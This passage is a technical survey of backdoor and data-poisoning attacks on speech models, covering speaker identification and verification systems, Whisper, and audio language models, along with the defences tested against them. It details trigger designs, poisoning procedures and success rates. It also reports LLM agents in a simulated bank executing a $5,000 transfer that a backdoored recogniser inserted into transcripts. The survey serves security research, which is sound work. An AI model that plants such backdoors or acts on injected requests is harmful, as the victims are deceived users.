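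The phase does change. If φ(ω) is the phase that the filter adds at frequency ω, its group delay is

τ(ω) = −dφ/dω

This is how late the filter releases the energy around that frequency. Xiong and colleagues apply the filter ten times in a row, with r = 0.9 and a centre frequency of 4,000 Hz, to audio sampled at 16 kHz. With these settings, the formula gives the following delays:

| Frequency | Delay |
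|---|---|
| 1,000 Hz | 0.15 milliseconds |
| 3,000 Hz | 0.8 milliseconds |
| 3,500 Hz | 2.7 milliseconds |
| 4,000 Hz | 11.9 milliseconds |

Listeners probably notice little because the long delays affect only a narrow band, above most of the energy in vowels. Hearing also depends more on the strength of each frequency than on its phase. But a delay of 12 milliseconds might be audible in a sharp consonant, and Xiong and colleagues did not run a listening test.

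A network that receives the raw waveform can learn the delay directly. A spectrogram discards phase, but a network that receives only a spectrogram can still learn the delay, probably because the filter preserves the magnitudes over the whole recording but not within each short frame. Frames typically start 10 milliseconds apart, so a 12-millisecond delay moves some of the energy near 4,000 Hz into a later frame while the rest of the speech stays almost where it was. This lag is the same in every poisoned clip, whatever the person says.

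Xiong and colleagues tested the attack on 251 speakers from LibriSpeech and 251 from VoxCeleb1, a collection of interviews and other media recordings. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded 94.7% to 99.7% of the time on three networks, one of which used raw waveforms. Accuracy on clean recordings stayed within 1.6 points of a clean model's. Two older attacks, PhaseBack and StealthPhase, overwrite part of each recording's phase with a fixed pattern. Their success rates averaged 91% and 76% in the same tests.

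Speech with only the phase changes activated the backdoor 99.8% of the time, compared with 0.3% for speech with only the tiny magnitude changes. Reversing the filter reduced the activation rate to 0.1%.

### Do the changes sound natural?

Researchers often present these triggers as harder to notice than added sounds, but the evidence varies a lot between attacks. The quality scores in the table come from UTMOS, a model that predicts how listeners would rate speech on a scale from 1 to 5.

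| Attack | Listeners | Software | Success over the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| JingleBack | Identified 45–89% of words, compared with 95% in clean clips | No test | No test |
| Raised pitch with hidden signal | Judged 98% of clips natural | Quality 1.29, compared with 4.08 for clean speech | 53% at 0.5 metres |
| Converted voice | Judged 100% of clips natural | About 1% of clips matched the original speaker | 80% at 0.5 metres |
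| Changed rhythm | No test | 98–99% of clips matched the original speaker | No test |
| EmoBack | No test, as the audio is unaltered | No test | No test |
| GDBack | No test | Quality 4.03, compared with 4.08 for clean speech | 78–99% at 1 metre |

Results on how natural raised pitch sounds conflict. In a test by Cai and colleagues, ten people judged five clips from each attack and found nearly all of the pitch-raised clips natural, but none of the JingleBack clips. Yet when Xiong and colleagues reproduced the pitch attack, it had by far the worst UTMOS score of the seven attacks they compared. The listeners heard one-second commands, while the UTMOS scores were for longer speech, and the two versions of the attack may also differ. A larger listening test on both kinds of speech could settle the question.

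Yao and colleagues also measured quality with PESQ. Speech with the rhythm trigger scored 2.25–2.37, and clean speech scored 2.43. PESQ normally compares a recording with its original, so clean speech should score close to the maximum of 4.5. The scores are therefore weak evidence that listeners wouldn't notice the change. The speaker comparison in the table reveals a converted voice only if the defender has another recording of the original speaker.

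A poisoned sample that sounds natural can still be detected by its wrong label, so Cai and colleagues also tested both of their attacks with correct labels. Even with 9% of the samples poisoned, the average success rates were only 81% for the pitch attack and 73% for the timbre attack.

Cai and colleagues attribute the pitch attack's low over-the-air success rate to a phone that may have missed the high-pitched signal. Their test on files suggests that the attack would still succeed about 65% of the time without that signal, so something else probably weakened the trigger too. Xiong and colleagues played GDBack recordings from a phone to a computer one metre away. The attack had its lowest success rate, 78%, on the network that uses raw waveforms. They give no figure for clean speech played the same way, so it is unclear whether the phone's effect on phase contributed to the results.

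The emotion and rhythm triggers could be the easiest to use in person, since someone can speak sadly or slowly without equipment. Researchers have tested both only on audio files.

### When ordinary speech resembles the trigger

Koffas and colleagues warn that some styles, such as low-frequency sound, may already be common in clean recordings. The trigger then appears with many correct labels during training, which makes it harder for the model to learn to link it to one label. The researchers chose effects that were unlikely to occur in their training data.

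It is less clear whether ordinary voices would activate a raised-pitch trigger. A shift of five semitones turns a 120 Hz voice into a 160 Hz one, which is a normal pitch for many people. But the software also raises the resonances of the throat and mouth by about a third, so the result differs from a naturally higher voice. The attack barely lowered clean accuracy on Google Speech Commands, which includes well over a thousand speakers, so not many of those voices can have activated the backdoor.

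A converted voice has a similar weakness. Cai and colleagues note that similar timbres can activate the wrong backdoor, and a user who sounds like the chosen voice might also activate one. Someone who speaks unusually slowly or quickly could activate the rhythm backdoor, especially if the attacker trained it with a small change in rhythm. Neither study measured how often users activate these backdoors by accident.

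GDBack has the strongest evidence against accidental activation. The model named the target speaker for only 0.2% of 1,000 clean recordings. The filter also has to match closely, since the success rate fell from 98.7% to 1.5% or less when Xiong and colleagues moved its centre from 4,000 Hz to 3,500 or 4,500 Hz. These tests used clean files, so they don't rule out activation by a microphone or phone line that happens to delay frequencies in a similar way.

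### Attempts to remove or detect the triggers

Filters have little to remove when the trigger is part of the speech. Schoof and colleagues tried fewer bits per sample, a median filter and lower sampling rates against EmoBack, but none of these reduced the attack much without also harming clean accuracy. Against GDBack, a low-pass filter at 3.4 kHz left the success rate above 96% but reduced the clean accuracy of two of the three networks to below 14%. The success rate is hard to interpret for those two networks, because they may have assigned filtered clean speech to the target speaker as well.

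Cai and colleagues tried to repair backdoored models by fine-tuning them on 10% of the clean training data, but both attacks still succeeded more than 45% of the time. Fine-tuning on 5% of the clean data had almost no effect on GDBack. Pruning lowered the success rates of all three attacks, but it also lowered clean accuracy.

Schoof and colleagues defended against EmoBack by pruning a small share of neurons from many layers instead of a large share from the last one. This lowered the attack's success rate by up to 41.4% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The pruning worked well when the trigger was a surprised voice but less well when it was a neutral one.

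Detecting triggered recordings as they arrive has been more successful. Wang and colleagues tested their detector, STEP, on files from three of these attacks. They scored it with the same measure as in their earlier results for STRIP, where random guessing would give 50%.

| Attack | STRIP | NEO | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| JingleBack | 88.4% | 50.2% | 95.0% |
| Raised pitch with hidden signal | 91.6% | 49.8% | 97.3% |
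| EmoBack | 76.6% | 50.2% | 97.7% |

NEO covers one 100-millisecond piece of a recording at a time and checks whether the prediction changes. It did no better than guessing, since a trigger that changes the whole recording remains in the uncovered parts. STRIP mixes in other speech, which can obscure an emotion. In tests by Schoof and colleagues, STRIP still missed many EmoBack recordings even when they allowed it to reject a quarter of the clean ones. STEP detected EmoBack mainly through its check for fragile predictions. Its equal error rate on the three attacks was 6.8–8.5%, so at that setting it would wrongly flag about one clean recording in every 12 to 15.

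GDBack might be harder for the fragility check to detect, because it still succeeded 82% of the time with 0.8 seconds of simulated reverberation. But it also succeeded 88% of the time with loud background speech, which reduced clean accuracy to 49%. STRIP and the other half of STEP test for this kind of stability.

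## Backdoors in voice authentication

Speaker verification checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be, as when a bank identifies a customer by voice over the phone. TrojanRoom, EmoBack and GDBack instead attack speaker identification, in which a model picks the speaker from a fixed list of people whose voices it was trained on. Verification is harder to backdoor because the people an attacker wants to impersonate usually aren't in the training data.

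### From a recording to a decision

A verification system works in three stages. In training, developers adjust a network on recordings of many people until it produces similar speaker embeddings for recordings of the same person and dissimilar ones for recordings of different people. The trained network f can turn any recording into an embedding, including recordings of people who were not in the training data.

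At enrolment, a new user records a few sentences x₁ to xₙ, and the system stores the average of their embeddings as the user's voice profile:

v = (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

At verification, someone claims to be that user and speaks. The system accepts the new recording x if

s(f(x), v) > T

where T is a threshold and s is usually the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

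Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and Ana's three enrolment recordings gave (4, 1), (3, 2) and (5, 0). Her profile is their average, (4, 1). If she returns and her voice gives (3, 1), its similarity to her profile is 0.997. A stranger whose voice gives (1, 3) has a similarity of 0.54. With a threshold of 0.69, the system accepts Ana and rejects the stranger.

A higher threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects the right person more often. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are equally frequent. When Li and colleagues tested several networks on LibriSpeech, ECAPA-TDNN had an equal error rate of 1.6% at a threshold of 0.69, while the d-vector, an older network, had a rate of 7.1%.

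### A victim who enrols after training

A bank customer may enrol months after the developers trained the model, so an attacker has no label for that customer to put on triggered training examples. The attacker could instead tie one trigger to every speaker in the training data, hoping that the model will then score the trigger as similar to anyone's voice.

Geometry limits how closely one trigger can match many speakers. If two speakers' embeddings are at right angles, an embedding halfway between them has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or 0.71, with each. For N speakers all at right angles to one another, the highest similarity one trigger can have with all of them is 1/√N, which is 0.32 for ten speakers and 0.1 for a hundred. Real speakers' embeddings are not all at right angles, but training pushes them apart. Either the trigger stays too far from most speakers, or training with the trigger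 pulls the speakers' embeddings together until the model confuses them.

In *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020) added the same quiet tone to recordings of every training speaker. In three of four tests, the trained systems accepted the tone at most 2.5% of the time. In the fourth, the tone passed as 99.5% of the enrolled users, but the equal error rate rose from 12% to 21.1%, which anyone testing the system would notice.

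Better triggers don't solve the problem. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CBW*, tested a tone, a raised pitch and a converted voice as triggers on three networks, including ECAPA-TDNN and the newer CAM++. With one enrolled user, no combination of trigger and network succeeded more than 24% of the time. On ECAPA-TDNN and CAM++, the tone never succeeded, and the equal error rates were also high, at 16.8% and 21.8% respectively.

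Success rates rose as high as 65% when a system compared each recording with five enrolled users and accepted any match. But enrolling more users also makes it easier for an ordinary stranger to pass. If a stranger matches one user with probability p, the chance of matching at least one of N users is about 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so a 5% chance with one user becomes 23% with five.

### A tone for each group of voices

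Zhai and colleagues solved the problem by using several triggers. Their attacker can change the training data but doesn't control the training and knows nothing about who will enrol. The attack has three steps:

1. Run the training recordings through a clean network and average each speaker's embeddings.
2. Sort the speakers into groups with similar voices, using a standard clustering method called k-means.
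3. Assign each group a tone of a different frequency and insert it into a share of that group's recordings.

The model learns to place each tone near one group of voices, which is much easier than placing it near all voices. The attacker then plays each tone to the verification system in turn. If the victim's voice resembles one of the groups, the system may accept that group's tone.

*CBW* gives a condition under which this works. Suppose the threshold accepts anything within an angle R of the user's profile, and the model places a tone within an angle δ of the centre of its group. The tone then passes for every user whose profile lies within R − δ of that centre. A threshold of 0.69 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so a tone that lands 10 degrees off centre covers every voice within 36 degrees of the centre. More groups leave smaller gaps between the covered areas, and Zhai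 and colleagues found that more groups generally increased the success rate.

The experiments used TIMIT, in which 630 people each read ten sentences, and 500 speakers from VoxCeleb, with a tenth of the data kept for testing. They used 20 groups, a poisoning rate of 15%, and tones 45 decibels below the loudest speech. An attack counted as successful if any of the 20 tones passed.

| Network and dataset | Equal error rate, clean model | One tone for everyone: equal error rate | One tone: attack success | 20 tones: equal error rate | 20 tones: attack success |
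|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 4.3% | 7.7% | 0% | 5.3% | 63.5% |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 12.0% | 21.1% | 99.5% | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 4.0% | 47.3% |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3% | 19.7% | 2.5% | 15.7% | 45.0% |

Clean models accepted the tones at most 4% of the time, so the poisoning caused the successes. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* calls the increase in the equal error rate minimal. That fits the first three rows, where the rate rose by about one percentage point, but not the last, where it rose by more than four.

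The need to try so many tones is a serious practical weakness. If one tone works for each vulnerable user and the system locks an account after three failures, the attacker has a 15% chance of trying the right tone before the lockout. This would lower even the best success rate in the table from 63.5% to about 10%. The tones also take time to play. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculated in *MASTERKEY* that a version of the attack with 40 six-second tones would take four minutes.

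*CBW*, by Li and colleagues, uses the attack to detect unauthorized training on a speech dataset, which works despite these limits. The dataset's owner hides the tones in it before publishing it. If the owner later suspects that a commercial verification system was trained on the data without permission, they compare how often the system accepts the tones with how often it accepts an equal number of strangers. A consistent difference is evidence that the system was trained on the data, even if the tones fail for many users.

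### One voice that resembles everyone

MasterKey, the attack by Guo and colleagues, returns to a single trigger but uses a synthetic voice instead of a pure tone. A clean model treats all pure tones as nearly identical and places them far from human voices, so poisoning has to move a tone a long way. The synthetic voice already lies in the middle of the human ones.

The attacker has no recordings of the victims and relies on public speech datasets. For this to work, a typical victim must sound like someone in the public data. Guo and colleagues measured how similar unseen speakers were to their closest match among the public speakers:

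closest similarity = average over unseen speakers i of max over public speakers j of s(i, j)

The average rose from about 0.5 with 100 public speakers to above 0.7 with 900. A trigger that passes for most people in a large public dataset should therefore pass for many people outside it too.

The attacker can't observe the victim's model, so they compute embeddings with a substitute model. For each public speaker j, they average the embeddings to get a centre cⱼ. They then look for the trigger embedding e with the smallest average distance to all the centres:

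e = argmin of the average over j of ‖e − cⱼ‖

The embedding e is only a list of numbers, so a second network turns it into speech. This network takes the words from an existing recording, such as "my voice is my password", and renders them in the voice that e describes. The trigger is about three seconds of ordinary-sounding speech, which the attacker adds to the recordings of every training speaker. A model poisoned with one sentence in this voice also responded to other sentences in the same voice.

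Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six trained networks on poisoned data in various ways to produce 53 poisoned models. In each model, they enrolled 310 people who were not in the training data and counted a similarity above 0.75 as a success. The table gives the results for one common training loss at a poisoning rate of 15%.

| Network | Trigger accepted by clean model | Trigger accepted by poisoned model | Equal error rate, clean | Equal error rate, poisoned |
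|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% | 100% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| VGG-M | 52.2% | 87.5% | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.7% | 78.3% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| AERT | 0% | 77.8% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 64.1% | 79.6% | 5.6% | 9.6% |

The paper's main result, a 100% success rate, applies to the D-Vector network and, with a second training loss, also to VGG-M. On VGG-M and ECAPA-TDNN, the synthetic voice passed as more than half of the users before any poisoning, so much of the attack's success on those two networks does not come from a backdoor. The fixed threshold of 0.75 also complicates comparisons, because the right threshold differs between networks.

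Guo and colleagues report that the attack's success rate stays around 50% at a poisoning rate of 3%, but this varies by network. On D-Vector, the success rate fell to zero once the poisoning rate dropped below 9%, or once fewer than three quarters of the speakers had poisoned recordings. ResNet-50 and AERT still accepted the trigger for about 40% of users at a poisoning rate of 1%. VGG-M's lowest success rate was 43%, below the clean model's 52.2%, so light poisoning may not have helped the attack on that network.

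The number of speakers in the poisoned data had as large an effect as the theory predicts. In one test, Guo and colleagues poisoned data from sets of TIMIT speakers and attacked 921 speakers from LibriSpeech.

| Speakers in the poisoned data | People impersonated, out of 921 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 201 |
| 200 | 245 |
| 300 | 862 |
| 400 | 921 |
| 500 | 921 |

For attacks by telephone, the researchers distorted the trigger before adding it to the training data. They added white noise, removed frequencies outside the telephone range of 300 to 3,400 Hz and reduced the recording to 6 bits per sample. The attacker then plays the undistorted trigger, and the phone network distorts it into something close to what the model learned. Attacks over the phone succeeded considerably less often without this preparation. For attacks that used it, the paper reports success rates of about 80% in one passage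 and an average of over 60% in another.

The researchers also played the trigger through a loudspeaker to an iPhone at distances of up to one metre and fed the recordings to four poisoned models. Most success rates were above 80% and barely changed with distance. In the telephone test, they called another phone, not a real authentication service, and ran the models on the audio it received.

### An attacker who controls the training

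In *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker fully controls training, as could happen when a company buys a finished model from someone else. A Siamese network processes two recordings with identical copies of one network and compares the resulting embeddings. It is trained on pairs of recordings, each labeled as coming from the same person or from different people. The attacker adds pairs that combine their own recording with someone else's and labels them as the same person.

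The attacker can do this in two ways. The first replaces some of a speaker's recordings with the attacker's. This works badly, because the ordinary training loss continues to push different speakers apart, and the attacker's recordings move apart with them. The second leaves each speaker's recordings alone and adds a reward for similarity to the loss in the poisoned batches:

loss = ordinary loss − Σ s(attacker's recording, centre of speaker l)

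where the sum runs over the speakers l in the batch.

| Attacker's recordings in training | Replacement, TIMIT | Replacement, VoxCeleb | Added reward, TIMIT | Added reward, VoxCeleb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 36.1% | 22.1% | 91.0% | 74.8% |
| A fixed set | 17.1% | 15.5% | 92.0% | 87.4% |
| One recording, repeated | 10.2% | 16.2% | 87.8% | 83.1% |

The added reward raised the equal error rate from 4.3% to 4.5–4.8% on TIMIT and from 12% to about 14% on VoxCeleb. Low poisoning rates were harder for the random selection because the model had to learn the attacker's voice in general, not just a few recordings.

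Zhao and colleagues compare these results with the lower success rates of the clustering attack, but the attacker in that attack can't change the loss. An attack also counts as successful if any of the attacker's recordings passes, and the tests used the same ten recordings as the training. The results therefore don't show that the attacker could pass by saying something new into a microphone.

### Corrupting the enrolment recording

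TUNER, an attack by Li and colleagues, adds a backdoor to a user's voice profile during enrollment, without changing the training data or the model. The attacker hides an ultrasonic transmitter near the victim's phone or smart speaker and switches it on while the victim is enrolling. The victim can't hear the ultrasound, but the microphone converts it into audible-range tones and records them along with the victim's voice. The system then stores a profile that matches both the victim and the tones. The attacker can later play the tones to pass authentication, while the victim continues to use the system normally.

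This task is easier than the ones above because the profile has to match only two things. If the victim's embedding and the tones' embedding are at right angles, a profile halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 with each, just above ECAPA-TDNN's threshold of 0.69. Mixing two sounds doesn't average their embeddings exactly, so the attacker searches for tones p that make the mixture x + p as similar as possible to both:

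minimise −α₁ · s(x + p, victim) − α₂ · s(x + p, tones) + α₃ · Σ |Aₙ|

In this formula, s compares the voice profiles of the sounds, Aₙ is the strength of tone n, and the weights α set the balance between the three terms. The last term removes tones that contribute little. A simple trigger survives the microphone's conversion better than a complex one. When Li and colleagues sent recordings of the victims' own voices by ultrasound, the average similarity to the real voice was 0.24 to 0.32, compared with at least 0.69 through an ordinary loudspeaker.

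The search varies the victim's words, the starting time, the volume and the room, so the attacker doesn't have to predict any of them. It also doesn't require access to the model's internals. The attacker makes small random changes to the tones, submits the results to a similar system and follows the changes that raise the similarity scores.

On sound files, the attack on ECAPA-TDNN verification succeeded about 96% of the time on average, and the victims still passed 97% of the time. Tones designed for ECAPA-TDNN also worked at least 97% of the time on four other networks, but only 71% of the time on SpeakerNet and 41% on a network built on the large speech model WavLM.

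In physical tests with the transmitter one metre from the phone, the success rate was at least 91.7% in three rooms of different sizes. With an amplifier and tones designed for long distances, it reached 89% at six metres. The researchers enrolled the victims by playing recordings of them through loudspeakers, not by having them speak live. Some phones picked up the ultrasound less well than others, and furniture or a wall between the transmitter and the phone would block most of it.

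TUNER affects one person at a time, and the attacker needs recordings of that person beforehand. Long enrolments weaken the attack, and its success rate was 81% when the victim spoke for six seconds and the tones lasted three and a half. Li and colleagues also expect it to weaken over time on systems that keep updating the profile with new recordings of the user. Enrolling again without the transmitter nearby should remove the fault because it is in the stored profile, whereas a user can't remove a backdoor from the model.

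### Why success in identification may not carry over

*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* tested the same backdoors on both identification and verification. The researchers used the ECAPA-TDNN model and the VoxCeleb2 dataset, which has 5,994 speakers, many more than in the earlier experiments. The attacker used up to 50 clicking sounds, each assigned to a different target speaker. The attacker added each click to 20% of the recordings of 100 to 250 other speakers and relabelled those recordings as the target's.

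In identification, a single click succeeded 97.5% of the time after the attacker poisoned 0.85% of the training data. The average success rate was 75% with 20 different clicks and between 60% and 69% with 50, depending on the volume. Some clicks worked much better than others, but the model almost never mistook one click for another. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point at most.

The researchers also tied one click to all 20 targets. The model then identified the speaker as the intended target 5% of the time, the same as chance, and as one of the other targets 95% of the time. This could still let an attacker into a shared account or through a door that any of several people may open, because the attacker only has to be identified as one of them.

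To attack verification, the attacker has to link the click to a substitute for the victim, the training speaker who sounds most like them. The attack succeeds if the model also rates the click as similar enough to the victim. With the 20 targets from the identification test, the best available victims had similarities of 0.33 to 0.73 to the targets, and most success rates were below 20%. With the 20 closest pairs among all the enrolled and training speakers, which had similarities of 0.75 to 0.98, several attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, but others still failed.

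Such close pairs are rare. Most of the 1,211 enrolled speakers had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with their closest match, even with almost 6,000 training speakers to choose from. The study also reports that the clustering attack did not work on VoxCeleb2. Both the clustering attack and MasterKey rely on the idea that a large public dataset contains a good stand-in for almost anyone, and this is the strongest evidence against it. The evidence doesn't refute MasterKey, which the study did not test and which uses a voice in the middle of all the speakers rather than one close match.

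### Defences

The clustering attack is easy to find in the training data, because a clean network places the tones together and far from speech. Activation clustering, which looks for a separate group among examples with the same label, found all the tones at every poisoning rate that Guo and colleagues tested. For MasterKey, it found 28% of the poisoned recordings at a poisoning rate of 15% and only 8% at 2%, because the synthetic voice falls among the real ones.

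They therefore proposed a defence that computes the average embedding of the whole dataset and removes any recording very close to it. In a test with 50 poisoned recordings and 2,500 clean ones from 50 speakers, it removed all the poisoned recordings and none of the clean ones. However, they designed the defence with full knowledge of the attack. An attacker who expected it could move the voice slightly away from the average, though it would then match fewer people. They did not test how much this would help the attacker.

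A defender with access only to the finished system can test recordings as they arrive. STEP, the detector by Wang and colleagues, needs only the system's accept or reject decision. Against the clustering attack on a d-vector system, STEP scored 99.8% (guessing would score 50%), with an equal error rate of 1.2%. SCALE-UP, which did no better than guessing on identification, scored above 98% on this system because it doesn't even out the volume of recordings first. STEP also detected tones almost perfectly in identification, so these results provide little evidence about triggers that sound like a person.

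The TUNER attack calls for checks at enrolment. Li and colleagues found that compressing the audio to MP3, reducing the bits per sample and removing silence left the attack's success rate at about 98% or higher. A median filter reduced the rate to 66%, but designing the attack's tones with the filter in mind raised it to 84%. The LipRead detector, which looks for traces that ultrasound leaves in recordings of hidden speech, missed 88% of the attacks. NormDetect detected 97.8% after the researchers extended it to compare the recordings from a device's two microphones.

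Simpler measures would stop some of the attacks without detecting the backdoor. A limit on failed attempts would hinder the clustering attack most and MasterKey least, because MasterKey needs only one trigger. A developer could also check that all recordings under one name sound like the same person. MasterKey puts recordings of one outside speaker under every name in the dataset, so this check might expose it, though nobody has reported trying this.

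### Laboratory models and deployed systems

Wang and colleagues note that real voice security mostly relies on verification, and that its users are people the developers have never recorded. Much of the newest research still concerns identification. Xiong and colleagues' GDBack study from November 2026 tests recent networks, but these networks choose only among speakers in the training data. Its high success rates therefore don't indicate how often a bank's verification system would accept the same trigger as a customer's voice.

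The verification studies have the opposite weakness, since their best results come from older or smaller models. The clustering attack and MasterKey both did best on d-vector networks, and Wang and colleagues also used one for their verification test. The clean d-vector network in the clustering study had an equal error rate of 12% on VoxCeleb, compared with 2.4% on VoxCeleb1 for the clean ECAPA-TDNN in the multi-target study. It is harder to make a trigger that resembles many voices when the network separates them as well as the ECAPA-TDNN does. TUNER's weakest result was also on the largest network tested, which had 316 million parameters.

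HSBC, Chase, Verizon and several other companies offered voice identification in 2022, according to Guo and colleagues. These companies keep their models secret, and none of the studies attacked their services. It is also unclear how an attacker would get poisoned recordings into their training data. Guo and colleagues suggest that the attacker could publish a dataset of accents or age groups that a company lacks, but their attack worked best when every speaker in the fine-tuning data had poisoned recordings. A company that mixed the attacker's dataset with its own customers' speech would lower the share of speakers with poisoned recordings, and on the D-Vector network the attack failed completely once that share fell below 75%.

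## A person's own voice as the trigger, and attacks on audio language models

A transcription model should write down the same words whoever says them, so unlike a voice authentication system, it doesn't need to tell people apart. It still picks up a lot about the speaker, though, and an attacker can train it to respond to one particular person's voice. That person's ordinary speech is then the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to play or say anything once the model is in use.

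### Two ways to connect speech to a language model

Voice assistants can connect speech to a language model in two main ways. In a cascade, a speech recogniser such as Whisper transcribes the speech, and a language model uses the transcript to select an action. An audio language model takes in the sound directly. Its encoder turns the sound into lists of numbers, and a small network called a connector converts these into the form that its language model uses for words.

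OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* covers both designs. It recommends a cascade for developers who want to inspect the text between stages, for example to store the transcript or run policy checks before the language model responds.

Such checks cover only the words. If someone says "send the report to Maria" quickly while a fan is running, the transcript contains nothing about the voice, the speed or the fan. If one of these triggers a backdoor in the recogniser, a reader may notice a strange transcript but can't see what caused it, and a colleague who repeats the sentence may get a correct one. With an audio language model, there may be no transcript, and a developer who makes one with a separate recogniser will see an ordinary request.

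Kang, Fang and Li (2026) point out in *AudioGuard* that most safety filters for language models read only text, and that a transcript often doesn't reveal who is speaking. Their filter also checks the audio for things like screams, a child's voice or an imitation of a celebrity. But an adult speaking normally would give it nothing to flag, even if that voice were a trigger.

### What the recogniser keeps

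A speech recogniser's internal layers contain much of what the transcript leaves out. Researchers measure this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the outputs of one layer. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used probes on the layers of a small Whisper model to tell 20 speakers apart. The probes were 97.5% accurate at the best layer and still 92% accurate at the encoder's last layer. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) identified accents with 97% accuracy from a layer of Whisper-large-v3. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), accuracy in classifying seven speaking styles rose from about 51% at the first encoder layer of Whisper-large-v2 to 83% at the last.

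A model can contain this information without using it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared audio language models with cascades built on the same language models. The audio language model Ultravox and its matching cascade nearly always agreed when sorting news stories by topic, and when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Even at recognising emotions in sitcom dialogue, three open audio language models scored only 30–44%, while the best cascade scored 52% from transcripts alone. But a model that makes little use of the voice in ordinary tasks may still learn to use it if an attacker's training rewards this.

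### A backdoor tied to one person

*You Are the Trigger*, a study from Imperial College London, calls this attack a speaker-activated backdoor. The attacker, who could be a dishonest supplier or employee, can fine-tune the model and has public recordings of the victim, such as a chief executive, politician or journalist. The victim activates the backdoor by talking, whereas earlier attacks with a voice as the trigger required the attacker to convert recordings into that voice.

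The training has two phases. The first makes differences between speakers more prominent inside the model. The attacker continues training it to transcribe audiobook readings by 251 people and adds a second task, which is to identify the reader:

L = L(transcription) + 0.3 · L(speaker)

For a recogniser, the attacker attaches a small classifier to the encoder to perform the second task and later discards the classifier, so the finished model has the same structure as the original. An audio language model doesn't need the classifier, because the attacker can train it to write the reader's label as text.

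In the second phase, the attacker fine-tunes the model on recordings of the victim with altered transcripts, mixed with correctly transcribed recordings of other people so that the model learns to treat everyone else normally. The researchers used two minutes of the victim's real speech and 18 minutes generated with voice-cloning software, and tested the attack only on real recordings from other sessions. Adding the cloned speech raised the attack success rate on Whisper-medium from 72.6% to 90.2%. Using four or six minutes of real speech instead of two made almost no difference.

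### A fixed phrase

The researchers tested three payloads, which are the outputs the attacker wants. The simplest made the model write "I am hacked" whatever the victim said. The main victim was the actor Judi Dench, who has recordings from 59 sessions in VoxCeleb2. The table gives averages over three training runs. Whisper and Parakeet are speech recognisers, the two Qwen models are audio language models, and FLEURS is a collection of sentences read aloud that the researchers did not use in training.

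| Model | Attack success rate | False positives, other VoxCeleb2 speakers | False positives, FLEURS | Word error rate on FLEURS, before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0% | 6.7%, 13.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 0% | 9.2%, 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 5.9%, 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% | 9.9%, 26.3% |

The Qwen models wrote "I am hacked" for about a fifth to a quarter of the FLEURS sentences. This probably explains most of the increase in their word error rates, since replacing a sentence with that phrase makes nearly every word wrong. Anyone who tried these models on a few dozen similar recordings would probably discover the backdoor. The researchers suspect that the text prompt given with the audio dilutes the backdoor, and that the second phase overwrites some of what the models had learned earlier.

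Judi Dench was also an unusually easy target. For four other actors, the average success rates on Whisper-medium ranged from 50% to 68%. The difference between Dench and these four was much larger for the audio language models. The 7B Qwen model averaged 20.5% for the four, and Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral averaged less than 20%. Whisper-large had the highest average, at 86.8%.

People who sound like the victim can activate the backdoor by accident. For each victim, the researchers tested 20 clips from each of 16 speakers whose embeddings were similar to the victim's. For Naomi Watts, 10.9% of the clips activated the backdoor in Whisper-medium, and 10 of the 16 speakers activated it at least once. For Judi Dench, the rate was 2.8% on Whisper-medium and 7.2% on Whisper-large, where the attack on her own speech was also more successful. Similarity alone did not predict which speakers would activate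 the backdoor. In a separate test of people with Judi Dench's accent, two speakers caused all 22 false activations on Whisper-large.

### Reversed meanings

The second payload is harder to spot in a transcript than "I am hacked" because it changes only one or two words. It removes a negation if the sentence has one and otherwise adds "not" where the grammar allows, so "I didn't sign it" becomes "I did sign it" and "we will pay" becomes "we will not pay".

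This is harder for the model to learn because the right output depends on what the victim says and most of the transcript stays the same. The changed words therefore received 50 times as much weight in training. Whisper-medium then made the intended change in 35% of the suitable clips of Judi Dench, compared with 3.4% for a clean model and 1.6% for clips of other people. Without the first training phase, the success rate was 12.6%.

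The backdoor also made transcripts worse for everyone, raising the word error rate from 3.5% to 6.3% on LibriSpeech and from 6.7% to 19.7% on FLEURS. Users might therefore notice that the model was unreliable, even if they overlooked a missing "not".

### An added bank transfer

The third payload attacks a cascade in which the language model can act for the user. The backdoored recogniser transcribes the victim's words and adds a request to transfer $5,000. Whisper-medium added the request to 93.2% of Judi Dench's clips, and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, used here as the recogniser, added it to 77.4%. The false-positive rates were 1.7% and 3.3%, respectively.

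The researchers then took up to 32 of the altered transcripts from each training run and gave them to four language models acting as agents in a simulated bank. The table shows how often each agent made the transfer.

| Agent | Transcripts from Whisper-medium | Transcripts from Qwen2.5-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
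| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |

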